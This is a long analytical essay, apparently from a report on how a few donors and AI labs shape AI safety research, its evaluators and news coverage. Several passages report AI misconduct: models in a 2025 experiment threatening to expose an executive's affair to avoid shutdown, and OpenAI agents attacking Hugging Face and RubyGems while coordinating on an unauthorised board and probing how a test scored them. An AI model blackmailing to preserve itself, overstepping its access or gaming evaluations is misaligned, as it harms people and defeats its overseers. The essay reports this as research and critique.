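Applicants may also censor themselves, which is the hardest mechanism to study because unwritten proposals leave no trace. The available evidence is mostly anecdotal. A reader commenting at Transformer complained that researchers who can't fund their own work have to fit their vision to that of someone who will. Critics of the AI industry report similar pressure in publishing. Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue in *Naming power* that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science journals will print. Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had, in effect, asked several of their contributors not to name power. None of these reports indicates how common self-censorship is.

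### What sponsors have done to other fields

Medicine offers much better evidence, because researchers have run thousands of trials with a common structure and most trial reports name the sponsor. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, pooled studies that compared company-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices with other trials. Its 75 papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored trials were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion and 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked. At that second ratio, if 50 of every 100 other trials found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would.

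The reviewers could not attribute the difference to poor methods. Sponsored trials were no worse on most standard checks and were better at blinding (hiding from patients and doctors who received which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The finding about conclusions matters for AI safety, where a paper can report a careful experiment and still end with an alarming or reassuring conclusion.

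A comparison of this kind has a weakness, because companies may choose to test better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed it by comparing trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own maker had paid for the trial. In her example, reported by ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac, another antidepressant, in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in just one of three others. Across her data, trial length, dose and the kind of patients explained little of the gap. Publication bias explained more of it, because trials with unwelcome results were less likely to be published. She suggests that registering trials in advance may help.

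Sponsorship doesn't always push results in the expected direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs and found larger effects in the studies without industry sponsorship. A sponsor's incentives depend on how it plans to use the results. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to want accurate results from animals, while an academic may gain more from striking ones. Yet 95% of the industry-sponsored studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 75% of the others, though that difference could be due to chance.

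Critics of AI funding mention the tobacco industry more often than any other case. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 10 of the other 75. Cigarette makers also spent decades funding respectable university research, much of it on causes of disease other than smoking. Those studies could be sound and still draw attention away from cigarettes. Critics on the left make the same complaint about research on extinction, which they say draws attention away from harms such as biased hiring software.

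Most of the evidence on technology companies concerns how many academics take their money, rather than what effect the money has. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at computer science professors at four leading universities in 2021 and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received some from large technology companies. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, a report critical of the industry, points to the companies' dominant presence at leading machine learning conferences as another source of influence. Neither finding shows that the professors would have reached different conclusions without the money.

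A donor with a cause but no product differs from a drug company partly in motive. Wyeth lost money if Effexor failed, whereas Moskovitz could move his money to fighting malaria if AI turned out to be safe, and by effective altruist reasoning he should. His grantmakers would find it awkward to learn that AI was safe, because they have built careers and reputations on the risk. But a donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe still has some reason to want to know how likely it is.

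The other difference is competition. Prozac's maker could pay for its own trials, and readers could compare the two sets. Independent AI safety research has few large funders, and most share a broad concern about catastrophe. The AI companies have reasons to publish reassuring results, but some of them promote the same worries. So nobody can apply the Cochrane ratio of 1.27 to AI safety. But the bias probably works in the same ways: sponsors choose the questions, authors stretch their conclusions, and dull results, such as a test in which a model behaved well, may go unpublished.

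### Studies of the AI safety community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of how this community forms its beliefs. Ahmed and colleagues call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. To learn how its members sustain it, they examined web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. A student might read a book about superintelligence, join a forum, take career advice from it, start work at an AI company and then read safety papers from the same forum. In their account, each step reinforces the others, and members who move into companies, universities and policy groups take the shared ideas with them.

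That is a plausible description of how beliefs spread, and it fits the mechanisms above, but the study has no comparison group. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study the AI ethics community in depth, and a study of climate scientists or economists would also find shared assumptions, favourite journals and students who follow their teachers' advice. The study therefore can't show how much of the agreement comes from grants. The paper also appeared in a special issue for work critical of power in AI. According to the issue's editor, Jenna Burrell, contributors reviewed one another's papers, so this criticism of an insular community was itself reviewed partly by like-minded people.

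Ahmed began the project in 2022 to see how Bankman-Fried's money would affect an already close-knit community. The collapse of his fund that November might have served as a rough natural experiment. If his grants had been sustaining the community's shared beliefs, it should have shrunk, but it grew. Other donors stayed, however, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, so the effect of money can't be separated from the effect of a startling new product.

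Events affect which risks this community discusses. *From Paperclips to Bombs* used a text classifier to track the risks people discussed on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum. After ChatGPT came out, discussion shifted towards more tangible dangers. Most contributors wrote about the whole range of risks, so the shift did not come from one faction replacing another. The change began with a product launch, which a simple account of donors setting the agenda would not have predicted. Donors may still decide which of the new worries people are paid to work on.

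People inside the field also disagree with one another. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, in which many departed from standard views. The interviewer asked them to set aside what others thought and give their own views. The interviews are useful evidence that the field has no party line on how a disaster might happen or what would prevent it. They are weaker evidence on whether the field agrees that the risk is serious, because the interviewer asked which work would most reduce existential risk, and people who thought the risk negligible were unlikely to be among the 17.

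Disagreement is less useful if nobody checks the results. According to Transformer, the field grew up largely outside universities, so it avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps also missed some of its strengths. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, searched ten alignment papers for independent checks, such as a replication or an outside audit of the main claim, and found none. He coded the papers alone, and with such a small sample the true rate of independent checks could be as high as 28%. Mainstream machine learning may not do much better. Still, a field that gets more than half its philanthropic money from one funder particularly needs checks by people who don't depend on that funder.

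### Safety and ethics as separate fields

If donors had pulled safety research away from work on present harms, safety and ethics researchers should rarely collaborate. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured collaboration between them in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. From these they built a network of co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

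Of the collaborations counted, 83.1% were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Random pairing between groups of that size would give about half. Researchers were also harder to connect across the divide. Five or fewer steps from co-author to co-author linked 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

The divide is real, but narrower than the headline figure of 83.1% suggests. About 51% of the repeat authors had work that matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller give separate rates of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, which fit the overall figure exactly if the calculation leaves out the mixed authors or assigns each of them to a side. In that case, the overall figure describes how separate the two ends of the field are, while the largest group is in the middle.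 Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that 58.0% of the shortest routes between the camps pass through the best-connected 1% of authors. The figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration comes from a few people writing a great many papers.

Ethics papers slightly outnumbered safety papers, by 2,959 to 2,874, which is some evidence against the view that money has driven ethics out of the conferences. But the choice of venues partly explains the result. Two ethics conferences supplied about 1,470 of the papers in the original pool, while the one specialist conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning supplied 130. The study also excludes preprints, journals and company reports, so it misses much of the work that safety donors pay for.

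Roytburg and Miller name separate funding streams, conferences and university departments among the things that keep AI safety and AI ethics apart, but they did not measure any of these. The timing suggests that grants were not the original cause. Belfield dates the first big group on fairness in machine learning to December 2014, a month before the Puerto Rico meeting, so the two communities were organising separately before Open Philanthropy made its large AI grants. Money may have widened the gap since then. A better test would be whether researchers stop co-writing papers with ethics colleagues after their first safety grant.

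### Did belief come before the money?

Safety advocates answer the funding charge by saying that donors pay people who already agree with them. The history supports this, since Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence years before Moskovitz had any money to give. In at least one important case, concerns about AI risk persuaded the grantmaker. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute and advised against donating to it. He later changed his mind about the importance of AI risk and oversaw the largest grants in the field.

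This answers the accusation that researchers sold their opinions, but not the charge about selection. In the example of the 1,000 newcomers, the donor paid only people who already agreed, and their share of the field still rose from 10% to 25%. To show that grants made no difference, advocates would need evidence that the same people would have stayed in the field without them. Someone whose salary came from a grant and who had no comparable job to go to is unlikely to have stayed.

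Researchers whom these donors did not pay are therefore the nearest thing to a control group. Geoffrey Hinton is the strongest individual case. Universities, the Canadian government and Google supported his career, and he had won a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, long before he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He has said he changed his mind after comparing how digital systems and brains learn. He is indirectly tied to the donors because in May 2023 he signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit with funding from Open Philanthropy. The donors helped give him a platform, but there is no sign that his opinion came from them.

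Yoshua Bengio, who shared that Turing Award, is a weaker control because Open Philanthropy gave his institute in Montreal a grant for safety research in 2017. When he launched the non-profit LawZero in 2025, its backers included Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes him as an influential spokesperson for AI safety. But his public alarm began in 2023, about six years after the first grant and within months of ChatGPT's release, so any effect the grant had on his views was very slow. The third winner, Yann LeCun, then worked at Meta and dismissed the danger, so great expertise does not lead everyone to the same answer, whether or not a donor is involved.

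AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading machine learning conferences about the long-run effects of AI. In its 2023 survey, 2,778 people responded, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. Most respondents worked on ordinary machine learning, so the concern extends well beyond the recipients of safety grants.

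AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has received money from Open Philanthropy, and its founder, Katja Grace, comes from the rationalist community. Only about 15% of the people it contacted replied, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. The median of 5% could also reflect people choosing a small round number when they have no good way to estimate. But the group's first survey, in 2016, produced the same median, before donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the subject. If that money had greatly changed the views of ordinary machine learning researchers, the figure should have changed too.

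## Are AI safety researchers court intellectuals?

A harsher version of the funding charge is that AI safety researchers are court intellectuals, thinkers who depend on the powerful for their position and supply arguments that justify that power. On this view, researchers who believed AI was dangerous before anyone paid them could still be useful to the companies building it.

### Rothbard's bargain

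The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard described this bargain in his essay *Anatomy of the State*. Rothbard thought that rulers are always a minority, so they can't stay in power by force alone and need most people to accept their rule, or at least resign themselves to it. In his view, most people take their ideas from intellectuals, so rulers need intellectuals on their side. Intellectuals need rulers too, he argued, because the public has little interest in their work and is an unreliable source of income, while the state can offer them a "secure and permanent berth" and some prestige. Rothbard later called the exchange a quid pro quo in his book *For a New Liberty*.

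Court intellectuals tell people that their rulers are wise or expert, that the rulers' power is inevitable, and that any alternative would be worse, especially conquest by a foreign ruler. A column from the Mises Institute adds that modern court intellectuals claim war and peace are too complicated for ordinary people to decide. Some AI lab leaders and safety researchers argue similarly that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so careful people should build it before reckless people or China do.

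The comparison has limits. Rothbard was writing about the state, which can tax and imprison people, whereas Dustin Moskovitz and Anthropic can only offer or withhold money and jobs. A researcher who falls out with one patron can look for another, although there are few to choose from because Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the philanthropic money. Rothbard also thought the masses passively follow intellectuals. That doesn't describe Americans in 2026 well, since many fear AI even though their president calls the danger a hoax.

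### The argument applied to AI

Applied to AI safety, the argument has three premises:

1. AI safety researchers depend on a few donors, or on the labs, for their income and standing.
2. Their work makes it look responsible to build systems that might be dangerous.
3. They keep quiet about conclusions that would cost them money or access, above all the conclusion that the labs should stop.

The argument also holds only if the dependence causes the helpful work and the silence. But a researcher who thinks a careful lab is better than a careless one might behave the same way with an independent income.

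Few critics, if any, use Rothbard's term for AI safety researchers. Several have made parts of the argument independently, and their versions aren't always consistent with each other.

### The TESCREAL critique

The best-known version of this criticism from outside the movement comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. They argue that people building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, use the language of safety to evade accountability for the harm their systems already do. The title of their 2024 paper includes the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These overlapping movements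 share high hopes for what technology could make of humanity. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces much of the drive to build AGI to ideas rooted in Anglo-American eugenics.

They also argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined task but can't properly test one whose uses nobody has defined, so the promise of "safe AGI" is empty (summarised in Jaiswal, 2025, *The TESCREAL Bundle*). This argument doesn't depend on who pays for the research or what eugenicists believed a century ago. Evaluators can reply that they test for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, without listing every use. But a model that passes those tests could still be dangerous in a way nobody tested for.

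The argument from history is weaker. The bundle includes both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, and technologists who want to build it as fast as possible, so membership doesn't help much in predicting what someone will do. Globaia, which published a guide to the seven ideologies, cautions that not everyone associated with them holds all the views described. The paper also differs from Rothbard on motive. His intellectuals serve power for money and status, whereas many of the people Gebru and Torres describe sincerely believe in the project, and some are the billionaires paying for it.

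Gebru told TIME that imagining a sentient machine helps to hide the poorly paid workers the industry relies on. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, warn more generally against "decoys" that distract critics from the networks of wealth and power behind AI. If they are right, a researcher could help AI companies without taking their money, by arguing about the wrong question.

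### Critics from inside the movement

In 2017, Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the rationalist blogger Ben Hoffman (2017) disagreed with people who thought the seat was cheap because the grant was only 3% of the money OpenAI eventually expected to have. He argued that if the money made little difference to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously the approval of a funder known for worrying about AI. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and he feared that newcomers would later read it as an endorsement.

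Commenters replied that donors had pledged $1 billion to OpenAI but had not necessarily paid it, so $30 million might have mattered a great deal. One objected that Hoffman saw only social manoeuvring, when OpenAI might simply have valued Karnofsky's advice. Hoffman answered that if the money did matter, then Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation that he thought was making AI more dangerous.

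*What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* later defended the grant, arguing that OpenAI would have existed without it. It recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was happy to have Open Philanthropy join but would not have minded a refusal. The argument is probably right, but it also supports Hoffman's view that OpenAI didn't need the money. In Rothbard's bargain the ruler pays the intellectual, whereas here the people worried about safety paid the lab and, if Hoffman is right, also gave it their approval.

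In her 2019 post *The AI Timelines Scam*, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused researchers of exaggerating, whereas the court-intellectual argument mostly accuses them of reassuring. In an email reproduced in *Conversation Among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, the blogger Zack Davis summarises her as arguing that people have an incentive to invent reasons for expecting AGI soon, because it makes their projects look important. He adds that he doesn't know whether she still thinks so. Michael Vassar, who once ran the institute under an earlier name, says in the same conversation that the community stopped thinking when it "got respectable". Researchers could both alarm donors and reassure the public, but each accusation needs its own evidence. AI has also advanced so quickly since 2019 that forecasts of early AGI look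 less foolish now than they did then.

Holly Elmore comes closest to making the whole argument. She spent a decade as an organiser in effective altruism and now runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and that she now believes it was serving Anthropic's interests. She also says that effective altruists in general reject a pause because supporting one would damage their reputation with the labs and reduce their access to them.

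### From funder to lab

Safety researchers depend on donors, but so does almost everyone at a non-profit. Gebru's own institute started with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. Staff moving between funders and labs is stronger evidence that safety researchers are court intellectuals, because a grantmaker who hopes to work at a lab has a reason not to offend it.

Two prominent people have moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, works on the design of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. The policy sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic too. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, an introduction to an interview with Elmore, quotes Carlsmith's statement that technology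 like Anthropic's had a significant chance of "destroying the entire future of the human species". Elmore publicly called him a "sellout" and dismissed his long post explaining the decision as "grade A cope".

Donors also help send less prominent people to the labs. Open Philanthropy has been the largest funder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and a commenter on Elmore's post complains that the charity still advertises dozens of safety jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI.

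People also leave the labs, sometimes at financial risk. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away. He later founded the AI Futures Project, one of Jaan Tallinn's grantees. More recently, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

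A list of names can't show whether the prospect of a job keeps people quiet. A better test would compare what grantmakers and grantees wrote about a lab before joining it with what colleagues who never joined wrote at the same time. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

### Does safety work make the labs look responsible?

Scaling policies are probably the best evidence that safety work lends AI companies legitimacy. Such a policy commits a company to certain safeguards, but it also lets the company claim to be acting responsibly as long as it meets conditions it wrote itself. Some advocates of halting AI development call this safety-washing. The way researchers define their field can have a similar effect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and several co-authors, focused on accidents caused by badly designed systems and left questions such as fairness and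 policy to other work. Researchers who follow that agenda can spend a career on how to build a system safely without asking whether the company should build it.

But a lot of safety research is alarming, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that lab researchers exist to reassure the public. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave AI models access to the email of a fictional company, and some of them threatened to reveal an executive's affair to stop him from shutting them down. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the purpose was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". The remark supports a different suspicion, that the labs choose some experiments for their effect on an audience.

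Warnings about AI can also help the labs. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, argues that people who warned about superintelligence inspired the creation of OpenAI and other labs by spreading the belief that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful. If so, the warnings helped the labs more than reassurance could have. But the people giving them were trying to prevent that outcome, so they can hardly have been trading their support for a position.

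### Did funders avoid a pause to keep access?

Elmore's claim about Open Philanthropy depends on her interpretation of a private exchange. People who replied to her post suggested less sinister explanations. One thought effective altruists simply disagree about how the public would react to a pause movement, how much safety work is possible inside the labs, and how likely a catastrophe is. Another pointed out that a funder that refuses a proposal could strongly oppose it, think it only just missed the bar, or hold a view anywhere in between. A third, who had never received money from Open Philanthropy, still found her argument unpersuasive.

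Other donors did fund her, including, by her account, the Future of Life Institute and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, has therefore also helped to pay for a campaign to stop companies like Anthropic. But the sums are small. PauseAI US planned to spend $440,000 in a year, roughly one-eightieth of the $35 million or so a year that Coefficient's grantmakers recommended for Redwood Research.

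Some evidence suggests a wider reluctance to speak. In a reply on *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a technical researcher who sometimes works with the labs says that the policy professionals he meets are "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause. They may be afraid of losing access to the labs, but they may equally fear that legislators will think they are cranks. The labs' own leaders have called for slower development since September 2026, so asking for a slower pace is probably less risky now than it was in 2023. If policy professionals become bolder only now that the labs' leaders have spoken, that will support Elmore's explanation.

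Donors can also drop a subject for reasons that have little to do with the labs. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, stopped funding several areas, including the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates and the possible moral status of digital minds. Moskovitz gave his attention and reputation as reasons. Grantees could reasonably conclude that they should avoid embarrassing their funder, which is a form of dependence even if Anthropic has nothing to do with it.

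### Opposing OpenAI

The clearest evidence against the court-intellectual argument is that safety groups have publicly fought a leading lab. When OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have weakened its non-profit's control, effective altruists joined legal scholars, Nobel laureates, Californian charities and Elmore's fellow critics of the company in opposing it. OpenAI eventually gave the non-profit a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, up from roughly 10–20% in earlier proposals. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also secured regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders. The attorneys general had the legal power to block the deal, so they probably influenced the outcome more than the campaigners did.

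In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. They included the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, and Encode, a youth-led group that had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode said Musk had not funded it, and objected that OpenAI had also demanded its communications about a California AI safety bill. OpenAI's head of mission alignment said publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

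OpenAI's subpoenas to AI safety groups suggest that these groups are not its court intellectuals. But several of the movement's donors had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, so attacking OpenAI need not offend them. Criticism of Anthropic is a better test, and there is less of it from groups that these donors fund, though there is some. Tallinn's fund supported AI Lab Watch, which graded Anthropic along with its rivals. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises the secrecy of a political group whose only publicly disclosed donor was Anthropic, even though Transformer's main funder is Coefficient.

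### How independent are the evaluators?

Evaluators, who test AI models and investigate incidents, can depend on a lab without taking its money. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, doesn't accept payment from labs for its evaluations, but it has used free access to their models. Access can come with conditions. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because it drew on sensitive information. METR said this was not true of its other published reports. Because METR disclosed the condition, readers can give the report less weight, but they can't know what METR would have written without it.

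A year later METR and Redwood published reports on the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. The findings embarrassed OpenAI, whose cooperation METR may well want again. METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. That interpretation is somewhat more favourable to OpenAI, but nothing suggests that OpenAI pressured METR into it.

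The work of investigators who don't need a lab's permission is a stronger test. In September 2026 Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx reported that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI had not disclosed the attack, according to Willison. A week before their report, the three had helped write another, on an attack by agents on disused wikis. Larsen was a co-author of *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, so at least one of the investigators came from the community that critics accuse of protecting the labs.

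### Could anything refute the label?

The label "court intellectual" fits everyone if it is used loosely enough. A researcher who is reassuring can be accused of justifying the lab, one who is alarming can be accused of advertising its power, and one who attacks OpenAI can be accused of helping Anthropic. Elmore has come close to using the label this way. In *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers*, Shapira lists the people Elmore accuses of selling out, including Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt, and Shapira himself. Rothbard's theory has the same weakness. He wrote that rulers teach their subjects to distrust conspiracy theories, so a believer can take even a sceptic's doubts as evidence for the theory.

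Comparing research groups' published responses to similar failures at Anthropic and OpenAI would test the argument. If dependence on donors with Anthropic shares affects what researchers say, groups funded by those donors should be gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI, and groups with other funders should not be. A researcher who gives up money or access to publish a finding, without pleasing another patron, should also count against the label "court intellectual". Kokotajlo's resignation is a good example, because he refused the agreement before he had founded an organisation that anyone could fund.

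The label fits many opponents of AI regulation at least as well. David Sacks advises the president, and Shyam Sankar's employer, Palantir, sells software to the US military. Both are closer to state power than a researcher at Redwood is. Their warnings about losing to China also fit Rothbard's account of how governments win support by making people afraid of foreign rulers. Sacks and Sankar may still be right about China, just as METR may be right about OpenAI's agents.

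Yann LeCun has continued to dismiss the danger from AI since he left Meta in 2025. This is some evidence that his Meta salary was not the reason for his view, although he now runs his own AI company.

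## Has the money changed what the press and the public worry about?

Critics of AI safety funding say that attention to human extinction makes the public, as well as researchers, less concerned about biased software, lost jobs, invasions of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. If they are right, donors who pay for warnings about extinction may be making those harms harder to address, even if the warnings are sincere.

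### The distraction claim

The claim became prominent in 2023, as political leaders began to discuss extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people assess risks in public, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords has similarly warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

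For talk of extinction to distract from present harms, it must change something, and that change must leave less attention or effort for those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, questions both steps. Frightening talk allegedly attracts investment by making AI sound powerful. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed gave people more reason to worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, companies might still work on present harms, because those harms damage their brands.

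The claim is also vague about whose attention shifts. Readers might worry less about bias, editors might commission fewer stories about it, or legislatures might hold fewer hearings on it. Evidence about readers doesn't show what editors and legislators do.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had another 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with their opening lines about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real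 headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same for each group.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they tested many hypotheses.

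| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
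| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in Study 1 they slightly increased it. Participants in Study 3 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

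The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which is what the distraction claim predicts. Its p-value was under 0.01 before the adjustment. The adjustment guards against false discoveries but also makes it easier to conclude that no distraction occurred. Study 3 is a better reason to doubt the result. It had more participants and found a slight rise, and a rough calculation from its unadjusted p-value rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points. But its participants were all American, so the headlines may still have distracted some of the Britons in Study 2.

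These experiments can't show what happens in a newsroom or a legislature. A participant can rate extinction higher without rating bias lower, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, citing an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms less visible. The experiments also measured the effect of only one brief exposure to headlines. Everyone in the control group had lived through the coverage of 2023, so any distraction it caused would be present in all the groups.

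Some people who campaign for AI regulation doubt that warning about extinction is effective. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in advocacy communications, argue that it has not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. If they are right, a donor who wanted to alarm the public would do better to fund stories about how chatbots affect lonely teenagers than stories about superintelligence.

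### What news outlets wrote about

News outlets covered present harms far more than extinction, at least until late 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that described at least one negative effect of AI. A language model sorted the effects into categories, and an article could count in several. Economic risks such as job losses appeared in about 25% of the articles, privacy in 13.6%, discrimination in 13.0% and existential risks (extinction and loss of control) in 7.2%.

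The model's sorting matched human coders' only moderately well, with an average score of 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the categories in which the model found at least 70% of the examples that people had marked. They also couldn't retrieve most articles behind paywalls. Counting articles gives a front-page warning about extinction the same weight as a short item about privacy.

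The same three researchers sorted coverage from six countries more accurately in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). A fifth of the American articles discussed failures and limitations of AI systems, but that category includes unreliable chatbots as well as machines that escape control. Within it, left-leaning outlets tended to write about weak guardrails, and right-leaning ones about catastrophe. In the 27-country study, existential risks similarly appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones. Conservative readers therefore saw somewhat more about extinction than other readers did, two years before a Republican administration began to blame such talk on effective altruists.

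Neither study covers 2025 or 2026, and neither reports whether the share of extinction stories rose as the donors' spending did. A study of that question would need to sort articles by year, and preferably compare newsrooms that took grants with newsrooms that didn't.

Present harms can also be neglected for reasons unrelated to extinction. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched papers from leading AI conferences for various risks. Misinformation, factual errors and discrimination appeared most often, while only ten of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to mental health and thinking, such as addiction to chatbots or the loss of skills. They suggest that companies and researchers focus on harms that are easy to measure and already policed by regulators.

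### Who pays for AI journalism

Donors pay for AI reporting mainly through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit launched in 2022. Its fellows train for three months and then work in a newsroom for nine, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Tarbell pays them, but the newsroom's editors direct their work. Hosts have included *TIME*, Bloomberg, NBC News and the *Los Angeles Times*. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, according to that publication's *Editorial standards and ethics*.

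Coefficient Giving has supplied 89% of the almost $26 million that Tarbell has received, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database built from public sources. Jaan Tallinn gave another 8%, and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, or less than 1%. So the main funders of AI safety research provide an even larger share of the money for this part of AI journalism.

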